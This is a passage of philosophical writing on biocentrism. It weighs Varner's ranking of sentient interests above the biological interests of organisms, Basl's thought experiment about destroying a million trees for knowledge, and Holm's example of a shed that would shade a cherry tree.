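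Animal Ethics objects that a view is no longer biocentrism if it prioritizes sentient beings. This is partly a dispute about a word, since Varner's view still gives every organism's good some weight. The group raises a better objection when it asks what justifies the ranking. If having desires matters enough to settle nearly every conflict, we may wonder why being alive should count at all. Varner has to answer with his argument that biological interests are real interests, but the case of the unconscious patient makes it doubtful that such interests count when nobody is there to care about them.

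In his 2014 paper, Basl gives the interests of plants very little practical weight. He imagines biologists who could learn something important about the origins of plant life by growing a million trees and then destroying them. He thinks this would be permissible if it had no harmful side effects, so a legitimate human interest in knowledge would outweigh the interests of a million trees. Moosavi questions a similar claim Basl makes about machines, because it isn't clear why even our weakest whims should take precedence over interests that are supposed to be genuine. Basl allows that destroying trees for no good reason might be different, but points out that few people want to do this and that it would usually be wrong on other grounds.

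Varner's ranking would rarely require anyone to give up much for a plant. A gardener could pull up weeds to make room for vegetables, and a family could fell an oak whose roots were damaging their house. The family would only need a better reason than having the means to do it. Holm's example of a shed that would shade a cherry tree shows when the tree's good could still make a difference. If the owner badly needs the shed and it will fit nowhere else, she may build it there. But if another spot would suit her equally well, the tree's need for light is a reason to choose that one, even if nobody will ever eat the cherries or enjoy the blossom.
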